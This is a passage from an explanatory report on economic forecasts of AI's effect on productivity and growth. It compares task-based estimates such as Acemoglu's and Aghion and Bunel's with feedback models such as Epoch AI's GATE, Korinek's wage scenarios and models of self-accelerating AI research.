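Economists who expect modest growth can cite the Danish data and the small rise in software releases. Demirer and colleagues connect their results to Acemoglu's argument that gains on single tasks add up to much less across the economy. Those who expect rapid change can point to the growth in coding from one generation of tools to the next and the rise in the share of research that Claude leads. Others fall in between, such as Todd, who thinks in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

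Few of these findings help decide between the two views. Explosive growth in the 2030s is consistent with the lack of a large effect on Danish wages in 2024, as modest growth is with programmers now producing far more code. The two sides also agree that human review is the current bottleneck. It has become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

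They disagree about whether it will last. Better coding models will add less and less if people must keep checking AI's work, but much more of the gain will reach finished products if AI can take over the checking. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That would make it a useful second check on human reviewers, but far from a replacement.

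## How do economists turn the tasks AI can do into a productivity forecast?

In the contract example, AI saved 5% of the work on contracts, and contracts made up 0.2% of the economy's labor costs, so the saving was 0.01% of the total. Economists use the same kind of multiplication to forecast AI's effect on a whole economy:

TFP gain ≈ share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

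Suppose it costs $100 to produce everything in a small economy, and $10 of that goes to data analysis. If AI makes data analysis 5% cheaper, the same output costs $99.50. Firms can spend the 50 cents they save on producing more, so output rises by about 0.5% with no extra labor or capital.

### When the multiplication works

This shortcut rests on a general result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, known as Hulten's theorem. The shortcut ignores how firms rearrange their spending once a task becomes cheaper. In a competitive economy, that hardly matters if the change is small, because firms have already divided their budgets so that an extra dollar brings in about as much in one place as in another. Moving a few dollars toward slightly cheaper data analysis therefore gains them almost nothing beyond the original saving.

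When a task becomes much cheaper, the way firms rearrange their work greatly affects how much output rises. The table shows the rise in output in the example, depending on how easily firms can use data analysis in place of other work (the elasticity of substitution).

| | Data analysis becomes 5% cheaper | Data analysis becomes 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the formula | 0.5% | 9% |
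| Firms need a fixed amount of analysis per unit of output (elasticity 0) | 0.5% | 10% |
| Firms keep spending the same share of their budget on it (elasticity 1) | 0.5% | 26% |
| Firms readily use it in place of other work (elasticity 2) | 0.5% | 90% |

All four figures agree for the small saving. For the large saving, the formula is close only if firms can't substitute data analysis for other work. In that case, even free data analysis would raise output by just 11%, because the other $90 of work still limits output. The formula also covers only existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of research.

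### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) split the formula's two terms into four inputs. The table shows each step of his calculation for $100 of output.

| Input | Value | Amount left from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | $20.00 |
| Share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | $4.60 |
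| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | $2.62 |
| Labor saving from AI | 27% | $0.71 |

AI therefore affects 4.6% of the economy and raises TFP by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The calculation includes the labor share because the 27% saving applies to wages, not to the buildings and equipment the same tasks require. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists a slightly lower labor share of 53.5%, which gives the 0.66% in newer versions of the paper.

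The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of tasks. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), which found that at current costs, US firms would profit from using AI for only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. The 27% is the average gain in two early experiments, in which an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% more productive and ChatGPT gave a 40% gain on professional writing.

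Acemoglu thinks even this total is too high, because both experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation. After allowing for these harder tasks, he estimates that the gain will be no more than 0.53% over ten years.

### How the same formula gives ten times as much

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the formula with their own reading of the evidence and forecast that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to annual TFP growth. The table compares their inputs with Acemoglu's and adds an illustration in which the first three inputs are all 50%.

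| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of output | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 40% | 50% |
| Labor share | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.71% | 6.8% | 7.1% |

The two papers' inputs differ by at most a factor of three, but these differences multiply to a factor of about 10 (3 × 2.2 × 1.5).

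The largest change is in exposure. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of rating individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this figure isn't a share of GDP but assume the two are similar. Much of the difference between the forecasts therefore comes from how researchers define exposure, not from disagreement over what AI can do.

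To estimate the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate, Aghion and Bunel started from the same study of computer vision as Acemoglu. His figure of 23% assumes that AI will cost as much in ten years as it does now. The study also projected the share if costs fell, and they cite an estimate that computing gets 22% cheaper each year. At about that rate, half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

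They raised the estimated labor saving by adding an experiment in which programmers using AI were 56% faster. Acemoglu had left it out because it tested a single, narrowly defined task. They also used the customer service staff's gain after three months, about 25%, instead of the 14% from the first month. The average of these two gains and the one from the writing experiment is 40%.

Taking the lowest and highest value they found for each input, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also made a forecast without task ratings, using past technologies instead. Labor productivity growth rose by 1.3 points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the US computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI is as important as either, it should add a similar amount. Firms invest more when productivity rises, so labor productivity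 gains more than TFP does. Cunningham's notes put the ratio at about 1.5, which turns a TFP gain of 0.68 points into a labor productivity gain of about one point, roughly in line with the historical method. A skeptic would dispute that method's assumption that AI is comparable to electricity.

The forecast depends strongly on assumptions about capability. A better model can help with more tasks, save more labor on each one and justify its cost more often, so an economist who expects better AI should raise all three inputs. Doubling all three makes the forecast eight times as large. The shortcut introduces a much smaller error. With the inputs in the illustration, a calculation that lets firms rearrange their spending gives about 8% or 9% instead of 7%, unless firms can very easily replace other work with the cheaper tasks.

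### How Penn Wharton and the OECD extend the method

Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, follows Acemoglu's method but finds that 40% of output is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's estimate. Both economists used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could complete. They coded the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using 0.5 for tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work.

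According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the codes as percentages. He counted a task only if AI could do more than half of it, so he left out the whole 0.5 group. Arnon includes that group and assumes AI can do 70% of the work. For the next group, where AI can do 90% to 99%, Arnon uses 95% and Acemoglu uses 75%. If Arnon's reading is correct, changing only this input would raise Acemoglu's forecast from 0.71% to 1.4%.

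Arnon also replaced the single ten-year total with a forecast for each year. He used the spread of personal computers, the internet and cloud computing to estimate how quickly firms will adopt AI. Within a decade of their introduction, 40% to 50% of workers were using those technologies. In his forecast, the share of tasks that AI affects grows from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades, and the labor saving grows from 25% to 40% over several decades.

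| Year | AI's contribution to TFP growth that year |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 points |
| 2027 | 0.09 points |
| 2030 | 0.18 points |
| 2032 (peak) | 0.2 points |
| Late 2030s | about 0.1 points |

In this forecast, AI makes the economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. Growth then returns almost to its old rate, so AI mainly raises the level of output. The forecast implies that we can't learn much about the eventual gain from mid-2020s data, because the effect in 2025 is only a twentieth of the peak effect.

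Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the OECD, extended the method in *Miracle or Myth?* by estimating gains for separate industries and then combining them in a model of how the industries trade with each other. Cunningham's notes list three effects in their total, including the direct gain within each industry and the benefit to that industry's customers, as when cheaper software lowers a hospital's costs.

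The third effect can reduce the total. If AI makes banking much cheaper but does nothing for haircuts, people may spend a larger share of their income on haircuts. Industries with slow productivity growth then make up more of the economy and lower its average growth. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease, after William Baumol.

In Arnon's forecast, shifts between industries have the opposite effect and permanently add almost 0.04 points a year. He assumes that the industries most exposed to AI will grow as a share of the economy, whereas the Baumol effect occurs when they shrink. Whether they grow or shrink depends on how much more people buy when prices fall, which task ratings don't measure.

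Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) repeated the exercise for 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. Their earlier range was 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, and they raised the top of it to 0.9 points. Forecasts also vary between countries. The same team's SUERF brief, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points of extra labor productivity growth a year for countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, where finance and technology are large sectors and adoption is faster, and 0.2 to 0.8 points for countries such as Italy and Japan.

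### Do these forecasts assume that AI stops improving?

Cunningham objects that Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's both effectively assume AI will not get better. Their inputs largely support this objection. The writing experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the customer service study is also from 2023. Aghion and Bunel allow AI to become cheaper over the decade, but they keep the saving on each task at the level of those experiments. The objection applies less to Arnon's forecast, in which the labor saving rises, although it takes decades to reach 40%.

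Even the assumption about costs may be too cautious, because computing that gets 22% cheaper each year is only one source of savings. Better models also need less computing for the same result. Zhu's quality-adjusted price for AI fell by about 40% a year, and Epoch AI's measure fell much faster. If Aghion and Bunel had used the 80% share that goes with halving costs, their forecast would have been 1.1 percentage points a year. But firms also have to pay to connect models to their systems and train staff, and those costs probably fall more slowly.

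Early data on time savings raise a similar doubt about Acemoglu's figure. He assumes a 27% saving on 4.6% of tasks, which amounts to 1.2% of all labor after ten years. Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey suggests that generative AI was already saving US workers 1.4% of their hours within about two years of ChatGPT's release. These are workers' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be, so the survey doesn't refute the forecast. But for the ten-year forecast to be right, the true saving so far would have to be well below what workers report.

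One reply to Cunningham is that ten years is a short time for a new technology. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because, as Aghion and Bunel note, they first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines and rearrange the floor. Suppose a tool spreads through the economy at a steady rate over ten years. If a much better one appears in year six and spreads at the same speed, it will be only 40% adopted by year ten, so most of its benefit will come after the forecast ends.

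This argument is strong when AI requires firms to reorganize or buy new equipment, but weaker when a better model goes into software a firm already uses, since it can arrive as an ordinary update. Slow adoption can therefore justify a low share of affected tasks, but it doesn't explain why the saving on each of those tasks should stay at 27%.

Acemoglu argues that AI will save less on tasks that are hard for it to learn. Kwa and colleagues' results partly support him, since models succeeded less often on messier tasks. But the models improved no more slowly on those tasks, so early results for hard tasks are a poor guide to the end of the decade. Adjusting for hard tasks also lowers his forecast by only a quarter, while the choice of other inputs can change it tenfold.

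*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a more recent working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three possible paths for rising AI capability. On the slowest path, AI affects 4% of tasks by 2030, a little less than Acemoglu assumes for a full decade. The MIT Stone Center lists a TFP gain of 0.7% over six years for that path, about the same as Acemoglu's total for ten. The gain comes sooner mainly because AI spreads faster, since the saving on each task is similar in both forecasts.

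### What a single saving leaves out

The formula includes the saving when AI takes over a task but not later changes in the task's cost. Suppose a translation costs $100 when a person does it and $73 when AI does it, a saving of 27%. If the cost of the AI translation then falls by 20% a year, it is less than $8 after ten years, and the saving has grown to 92%. Jones and Tonetti, who studied automation in past US data, find that most of the gain from automation comes from moving work to machines that keep improving quickly.

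*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that Acemoglu leaves out research. It argues that productivity growth could double if deep learning let more scientific fields advance by using computers in place of labor. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out, and say their estimate may be too low for that reason. They add that it may be too high because a few large companies control the data and computing power that new AI firms need.

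The formula also has an upper limit. Even if AI affected every task in the economy and saved all the labor in each, the result would be a gain of 57% over ten years (100% × 100% × 57% × 100%). An economy growing by 30% a year would grow that much in less than two years. No inputs could make the formula forecast explosive growth, so a small result is not evidence against it.

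## What happens to growth in models where AI keeps improving?

Acemoglu's formula counts each cost saving once. Models that forecast explosive growth add a feedback loop in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more and better AI, which raises output again. Growth may then speed up for a few years or keep accelerating, depending on a handful of assumptions.

### More workers or more ideas

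Trammell and Korinek review these models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) and distinguish two kinds of feedback. In the first, AI lets capital "self-replicate". If AI systems and robots can do people's work, the economy can increase its supply of labor by building more of them. In the second, AI lets capital "self-improve" by finding new ideas that make production more efficient.

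Today, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 32% if capital's share of income is 0.4 (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), because there aren't twice as many people to work with them. If AI could do all the work, doubling the machines and AI systems would double output. The economy would then grow as fast as its capital:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

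Suppose such an economy invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, the economy grows about 3.3% a year. If a dollar of chips and robots produces a dollar of output a year, it grows 20%. Copying labor therefore leads to very fast growth only if digital workers are cheap compared with what they produce.

The second kind of feedback has to overcome the growing difficulty of research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. In economists' usual growth models, long-run growth is proportional to the growth rate of research effort. Growth ten times as fast would therefore require research effort to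 double about every 16 months.

The number of human researchers can't grow that quickly, but computing power can. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If chips could do everything a researcher does, research effort could easily grow fast enough. If research also needs clinical trials, laboratories or human judgment, those will slow it down.

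Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base their case for explosive growth partly on the argument that doubling the number of machines and AI workers could more than double output. Twice as many of both could produce twice as much with existing technology, and the additional AI workers would also find new ideas that raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

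### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI development connects to the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software, which increases effective compute. Some of this compute trains AI, which raises the share of tasks it can do. The rest runs the trained models, which determines how many digital workers are available for each automated task. Digital workers, people and other capital produce the economy's output. People consume part of it, and the rest pays for the next round of investment.

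An imaginary planner decides how much to invest at each stage to give people the most valuable consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much work any amount of computing power will automate. Real investors don't know this. They also compete with each other and keep only part of the benefits of their research.

With the model's default settings, growth reaches 23% a year in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% once AI can do only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50% to 70% of them. In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so the model's planner is willing to spend heavily to automate their work sooner.

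Potlogea and Ho added three optional features to make the model more realistic. One lowers investment because AI companies don't capture all the benefits of their research. Another makes investors unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. The third assumes that workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

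The first two additions lower the planner's initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than companies actually spend. Either the model leaves out something important, or investors are making an enormous mistake. Potlogea and Ho lean partly toward the second explanation and think current investment may be too low. But the model doesn't treat robotics or adoption delays separately, and either could make investors much more cautious. It also leaves out some forces that would speed up growth, such as productivity gains unrelated to AI.

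### Why some models slow down at bottlenecks

Suppose a process takes ten hours and AI makes half of it ten times faster. The process now takes 5.5 hours, so the same people can complete it 1.8 times as often. Even if AI did its half instantly, the process would still take five hours, and output would only double.

This assumes that the two halves can't replace each other at all. The table shows how the result changes with the elasticity of substitution between tasks when people and equipment can move to wherever they are most useful.

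| Elasticity | AI makes half of the work ten times faster | AI makes half of the work infinitely fast | AI makes 90% of the work infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times the output | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 2 times | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| 0.6 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit | No limit |

At any elasticity below 1, output has a ceiling until AI can do everything. GATE's default elasticity is about 0.6, so its bottlenecks are fairly weak. At this elasticity, making 30% of the work infinitely fast can raise output about 2.4-fold. Growth would average 4.6% a year if that took 20 years and 25% if it took four. Rapid automation can therefore produce very high growth for a while, even in an economy with bottlenecks.

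Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume stronger bottlenecks and use past automation to estimate how fast future automation will proceed. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with machines improving as fast as they did, because the work still done by people would have limited output.

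Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated in each period, which weakens their evidence. They call this step "heroic" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

Their model includes both kinds of feedback, since automation helps produce goods and also the ideas that lead to more automation. If automation continues at the pace of the whole private economy, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the result means only that nothing in the model stops the acceleration. The explosion happens only when AI takes over the last human tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of deciding which matrix to invert, which a person still has to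 do even though a computer can invert the matrix almost instantly.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these bottlenecks. But some critics mainly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and argues that it will reach at least 30% by then because automation will happen sooner. Data from the computer industry can't refute this, since the industry never had machines that could do most of its own engineering.

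### Why wages can rise and then fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how automation affects workers. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do steadily harder tasks over time. They also assume that one task can't easily replace another.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of 300 people, but only on tasks that someone has automated. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equally important tasks, output is:

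output = 1 / (a² / M + (1 − a)² / L)

Here a is the share of tasks automated, L is labor (100 workers count as 1) and M is the work that machines can do, measured in the same units (the work of 300 workers counts as 3). The formula applies until human labor stops being scarce, which happens at 75% automation in this case. After that, output is L + M. The table shows output and wages, scaled so that both equal 1 before automation, and wages with three times as many machines.

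| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Wage with three times as many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

At first, automation makes workers more valuable, because machines produce plenty of the automated part of the work and employers compete for people to do the rest. At 75% automation, so few tasks remain for people that some workers would have to compete with machines. Employers won't pay workers more than it costs to rent a machine for the same work, so wages fall.

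Having more machines delays the fall in wages, because the remaining human tasks stay scarce for longer. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do every task, wages collapse no matter how many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, some tasks always remain too complex to automate, and output and wages both grow at roughly historical rates. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts this growth at about 2% a year. Machines can do every task within 20 years in the second scenario and within five in the third, a range taken from an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In these two scenarios, growth is up to about ten times as fast as in the first, but wages collapse shortly before full automation. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long series of tasks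 that are harder to automate. Wages fall during the burst, then recover as the economy builds enough machines to make human labor scarce again.

Some additions to the model change its predictions for growth and wages. If production needs minerals or other resources that can't increase, growth eventually stops and wages still collapse. If automation also speeds up innovation, wages benefit along with profits, and enough of it can make growth explosive. If societies reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep growing even if machines were able to do everything.

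### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

The working paper by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues applies a similar model to the United States until 2030. It takes AI's progress and adoption as inputs and calculates how they would affect the economy. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* gives the resulting GDP in 2025 prices.

| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | US GDP in 2030 | Compared with no AI |
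|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Has about the same effect as the internet | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% |
| Substantial | Can do half of knowledge work, but firms don't use it for everything it can do | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% |
| Extreme | Outperforms people at most knowledge work and needs almost no help | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% |

Growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 in the extreme scenario. This requires AI to improve itself repeatedly, firms to adopt it very quickly and almost no new knowledge tasks to appear for people. At IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said AI would do almost all knowledge-based tasks in this scenario. In the working paper's abstract, the share of today's cognitive work that AI actually takes over is lower, at almost half.

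Wages follow the pattern in Korinek and Suh's model. In the extreme scenario, wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other jobs are 34% higher, because electricians and construction workers become scarce compared with everything AI can produce. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

In all three scenarios, new ideas from faster research raise labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and a larger research effort takes years to produce results. This is probably an underestimate, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Almost all of the 15% growth in the model comes from AI taking over existing work. Growth would probably slow again once AI had taken over most of that work, unless robots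 or faster research provided another boost. The model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. But the scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, so GDP figures up to then may not help much in telling them apart. Early signs are more likely to come from the inputs, such as how much work firms let AI do by itself.

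### From an explosion in capabilities to 4% or 5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to grow explosively and think this has already begun. They still consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They don't call this a forecast, and they stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

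One useful way to check a growth forecast is to think first about how much richer people would be in 15 years. Growth of 4.7% a year would double their income, which already seems like a lot. Growth of 16.6% a year would multiply it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. This check can't show which level of income is realistic.

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. Their objection is that five things would all have to happen in practice:

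- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes.
- Firms invest enough, and someone can buy the output.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The effect of automation on economic growth depends on how much of their money people spend on automated goods. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 50% a year and the output of everything else by 2%. If people spend half their money on automated goods, the economy grows by about 26%. If these goods become so cheap that they account for only 5% of spending, the economy grows by about 4.4%. People might then spend most of their money on housing, land or the attention of other people, which AI can't easily make more of.

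Jones's account of weak links supports the concern about cyber incidents. If production depends on every link in a chain, an attack on one link, such as the financial system, can stop the others. AI could therefore become dangerous before its largest economic benefits arrive.

Double-digit growth is more likely than the list of conditions may make it seem. If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, all five would be met about a third of the time. The conditions are also likely to be met together, since AI that could automate research would probably automate other work quickly too. They may not all be necessary, either, as Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with very little contribution from faster research.

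Supporters of explosive growth also cite precedents for it. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that growth sped up greatly after the Industrial Revolution and probably also after the invention of farming. Many countries have also had double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. These cases show that an economy can build factories and retrain workers fast enough for such growth, but those countries could copy existing technology. The earlier accelerations are closer to what AI would have to achieve, but they took much longer than 15 years.

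Neither side can settle the matter with a theoretical model. Damon Binder argues that AGI would cause an "industrial explosion". Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analysis shows that such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The same is true of GATE, and of models in which bottlenecks keep growth low.

### Can automated AI research sustain its own acceleration?

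AI companies report that their models do a growing share of AI research. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next one.

Suppose AI capability doubles in a year, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last. If every doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next two doublings take 16 and 21 months, so progress slows down even though AI is speeding up research. If every doubling makes research three times as fast, the next two take eight months and about five months, so progress accelerates. In theory, an endless series of doublings would then fit into three years, including the first.

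Cunningham and eight coauthors study this feedback in a paper that two of them discuss in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to feedback strong enough to sustain an acceleration. It is already happening by the first definition. Cunningham and his coauthors don't claim that the feedback already meets the second, but they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

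They say an acceleration could fizzle out if researchers run short of data or computing power, if experiments take too long, or if AI becomes good at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they call their own estimates of the feedback very loose.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only up to a certain height. A company that starts using such an agent may see a burst of improvements as it collects all those within the agent's reach. Further gains then depend on people or a more capable agent. A few months of faster progress are therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

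*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of AI improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli asks when AI progress would keep accelerating even if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed the same.

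His model of a laboratory works like the economy in the wage example, with AI in place of machines. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 300 more. If AI can do half of the tasks, research output is three times what people would achieve alone. Making AI infinitely efficient would raise output to only four times that level, because people would still have to do the other half. Output would also be four times as high if AI could do every task but were no more efficient, because the same computing power would be spread over more tasks. But if AI could do 90% of the tasks and were efficient enough to do the work of 10,000 researchers, output would be 55 times what people would achieve alone.

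Sustained acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli defines a return for each:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η is how strongly better technology raises efficiency, and μ is how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Both returns must be above 1. A return of 2, for example, means that doubling research effort leads to two doublings of that kind of progress, which is more than enough to sustain the next round.

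He estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. That share is close to half mainly because the efficiency return is so near the threshold, and it isn't a precise probability.

The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizons, so it shares their bias toward software tasks that a computer can score. Tadepalli also has to assume how common very long research tasks are. If AI improves more slowly at choosing good experiments than at completing well-defined tasks, the true capability return is lower than estimated. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train AI and run experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an acceleration even if both returns were above 1.

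### Which numbers decide the result

The models differ less in their basic structure than in the numbers that go into them.

| What the models need to know | Values in use | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| How easily one task can replace another | About 0.6 in GATE, 0.5 in Anthropic's scenarios and less in Jones and Tonetti | Poor: estimates range from below 1 to above 1 |
| How fast AI takes over tasks | From a continuation of past trends to full automation within five years | Some data on the past, but mostly assumptions about the future |
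| How quickly ideas become harder to find | US research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant | Fairly good for the past US economy, less certain for AI research |
| How fast AI becomes more efficient | An efficiency return of 1.07 in Tadepalli's main estimate | Poor: existing estimates of the underlying rate differ about tenfold |
| How much better AI speeds up algorithmic progress | Loose first estimates by Cunningham and his coauthors | Very poor: two of the authors call it the most uncertain link |
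| How much people will invest | 24% of world output at the start of GATE | Actual spending is known and much lower, but future spending isn't |

The speed of automation probably matters most for growth over the next five years. Anthropic's three scenarios all use an elasticity of 0.5, so the gap between 1.6% and 32.4% comes from assumptions about what AI can do and how firms use it. Over several decades, the elasticity becomes much more important. A few tasks that AI can't do are enough to limit output if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

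Economists have little direct evidence on this elasticity. Korinek and colleagues base their value of 0.5 on a study that compared three broad groups of occupations. How easily a hospital can replace office workers with other staff may be a poor guide to whether it can replace a doctor's judgment with more computer analysis. Past data also come from a time when machines could do only some tasks, whereas forecasts of explosive growth concern machines that can do nearly all of them.

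The efficiency of AI systems should be easier to measure. Tadepalli finds that knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Research sustains its acceleration in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. AI companies already have much of the relevant data, and Cunningham and his coauthors have published a list of the data they want released.

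## How far apart are the growth forecasts, and is the dispute about AI or about the economy?

Economists who multiply the saving per task by the share of tasks AI affects get small growth forecasts, while models in which the output from AI is reinvested in more AI can give very large ones. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects forecasts of both kinds and reports that most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, while most people in the AI field expect between 3 and 30.

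There are exceptions on both sides. Korinek and Suh are economists, but growth reaches 18% a year in one of their scenarios. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimate a gain of 2.5 percentage points in growth. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch AI's GATE model, says that with some reasonable inputs the model gives average US growth of 30% over the next ten years, but he thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive.

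### Why the entries are hard to compare

The table shows part of the collection, including forecasts by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank (ECB).

| Forecast | Points a year | Place | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | United States | Ten years | TFP |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | United States | Until 2035 | Productivity and GDP |
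| IMF | 0.2 | Europe | Five years | Productivity |
| ECB | 0.29 | Euro area | Ten years | TFP |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4 to 1.3 | Countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom | Ten years | Labor productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | United States | Ten years after widespread adoption | Labor productivity |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | United States | First ten years of a 20-year scenario | Productivity and output |
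| Korinek and Suh | 18 | A model economy | If AI can do everything within 20 years | Total output growth |
| GATE | 30 | World | By 2035 | Total output growth |

The two largest figures are for total growth, including growth that would happen without AI. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so GATE's 30% is about 27 points above the recent rate. At the low end, Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP growth correspond to about 0.1 points of labor productivity growth, the measure that Goldman Sachs uses.

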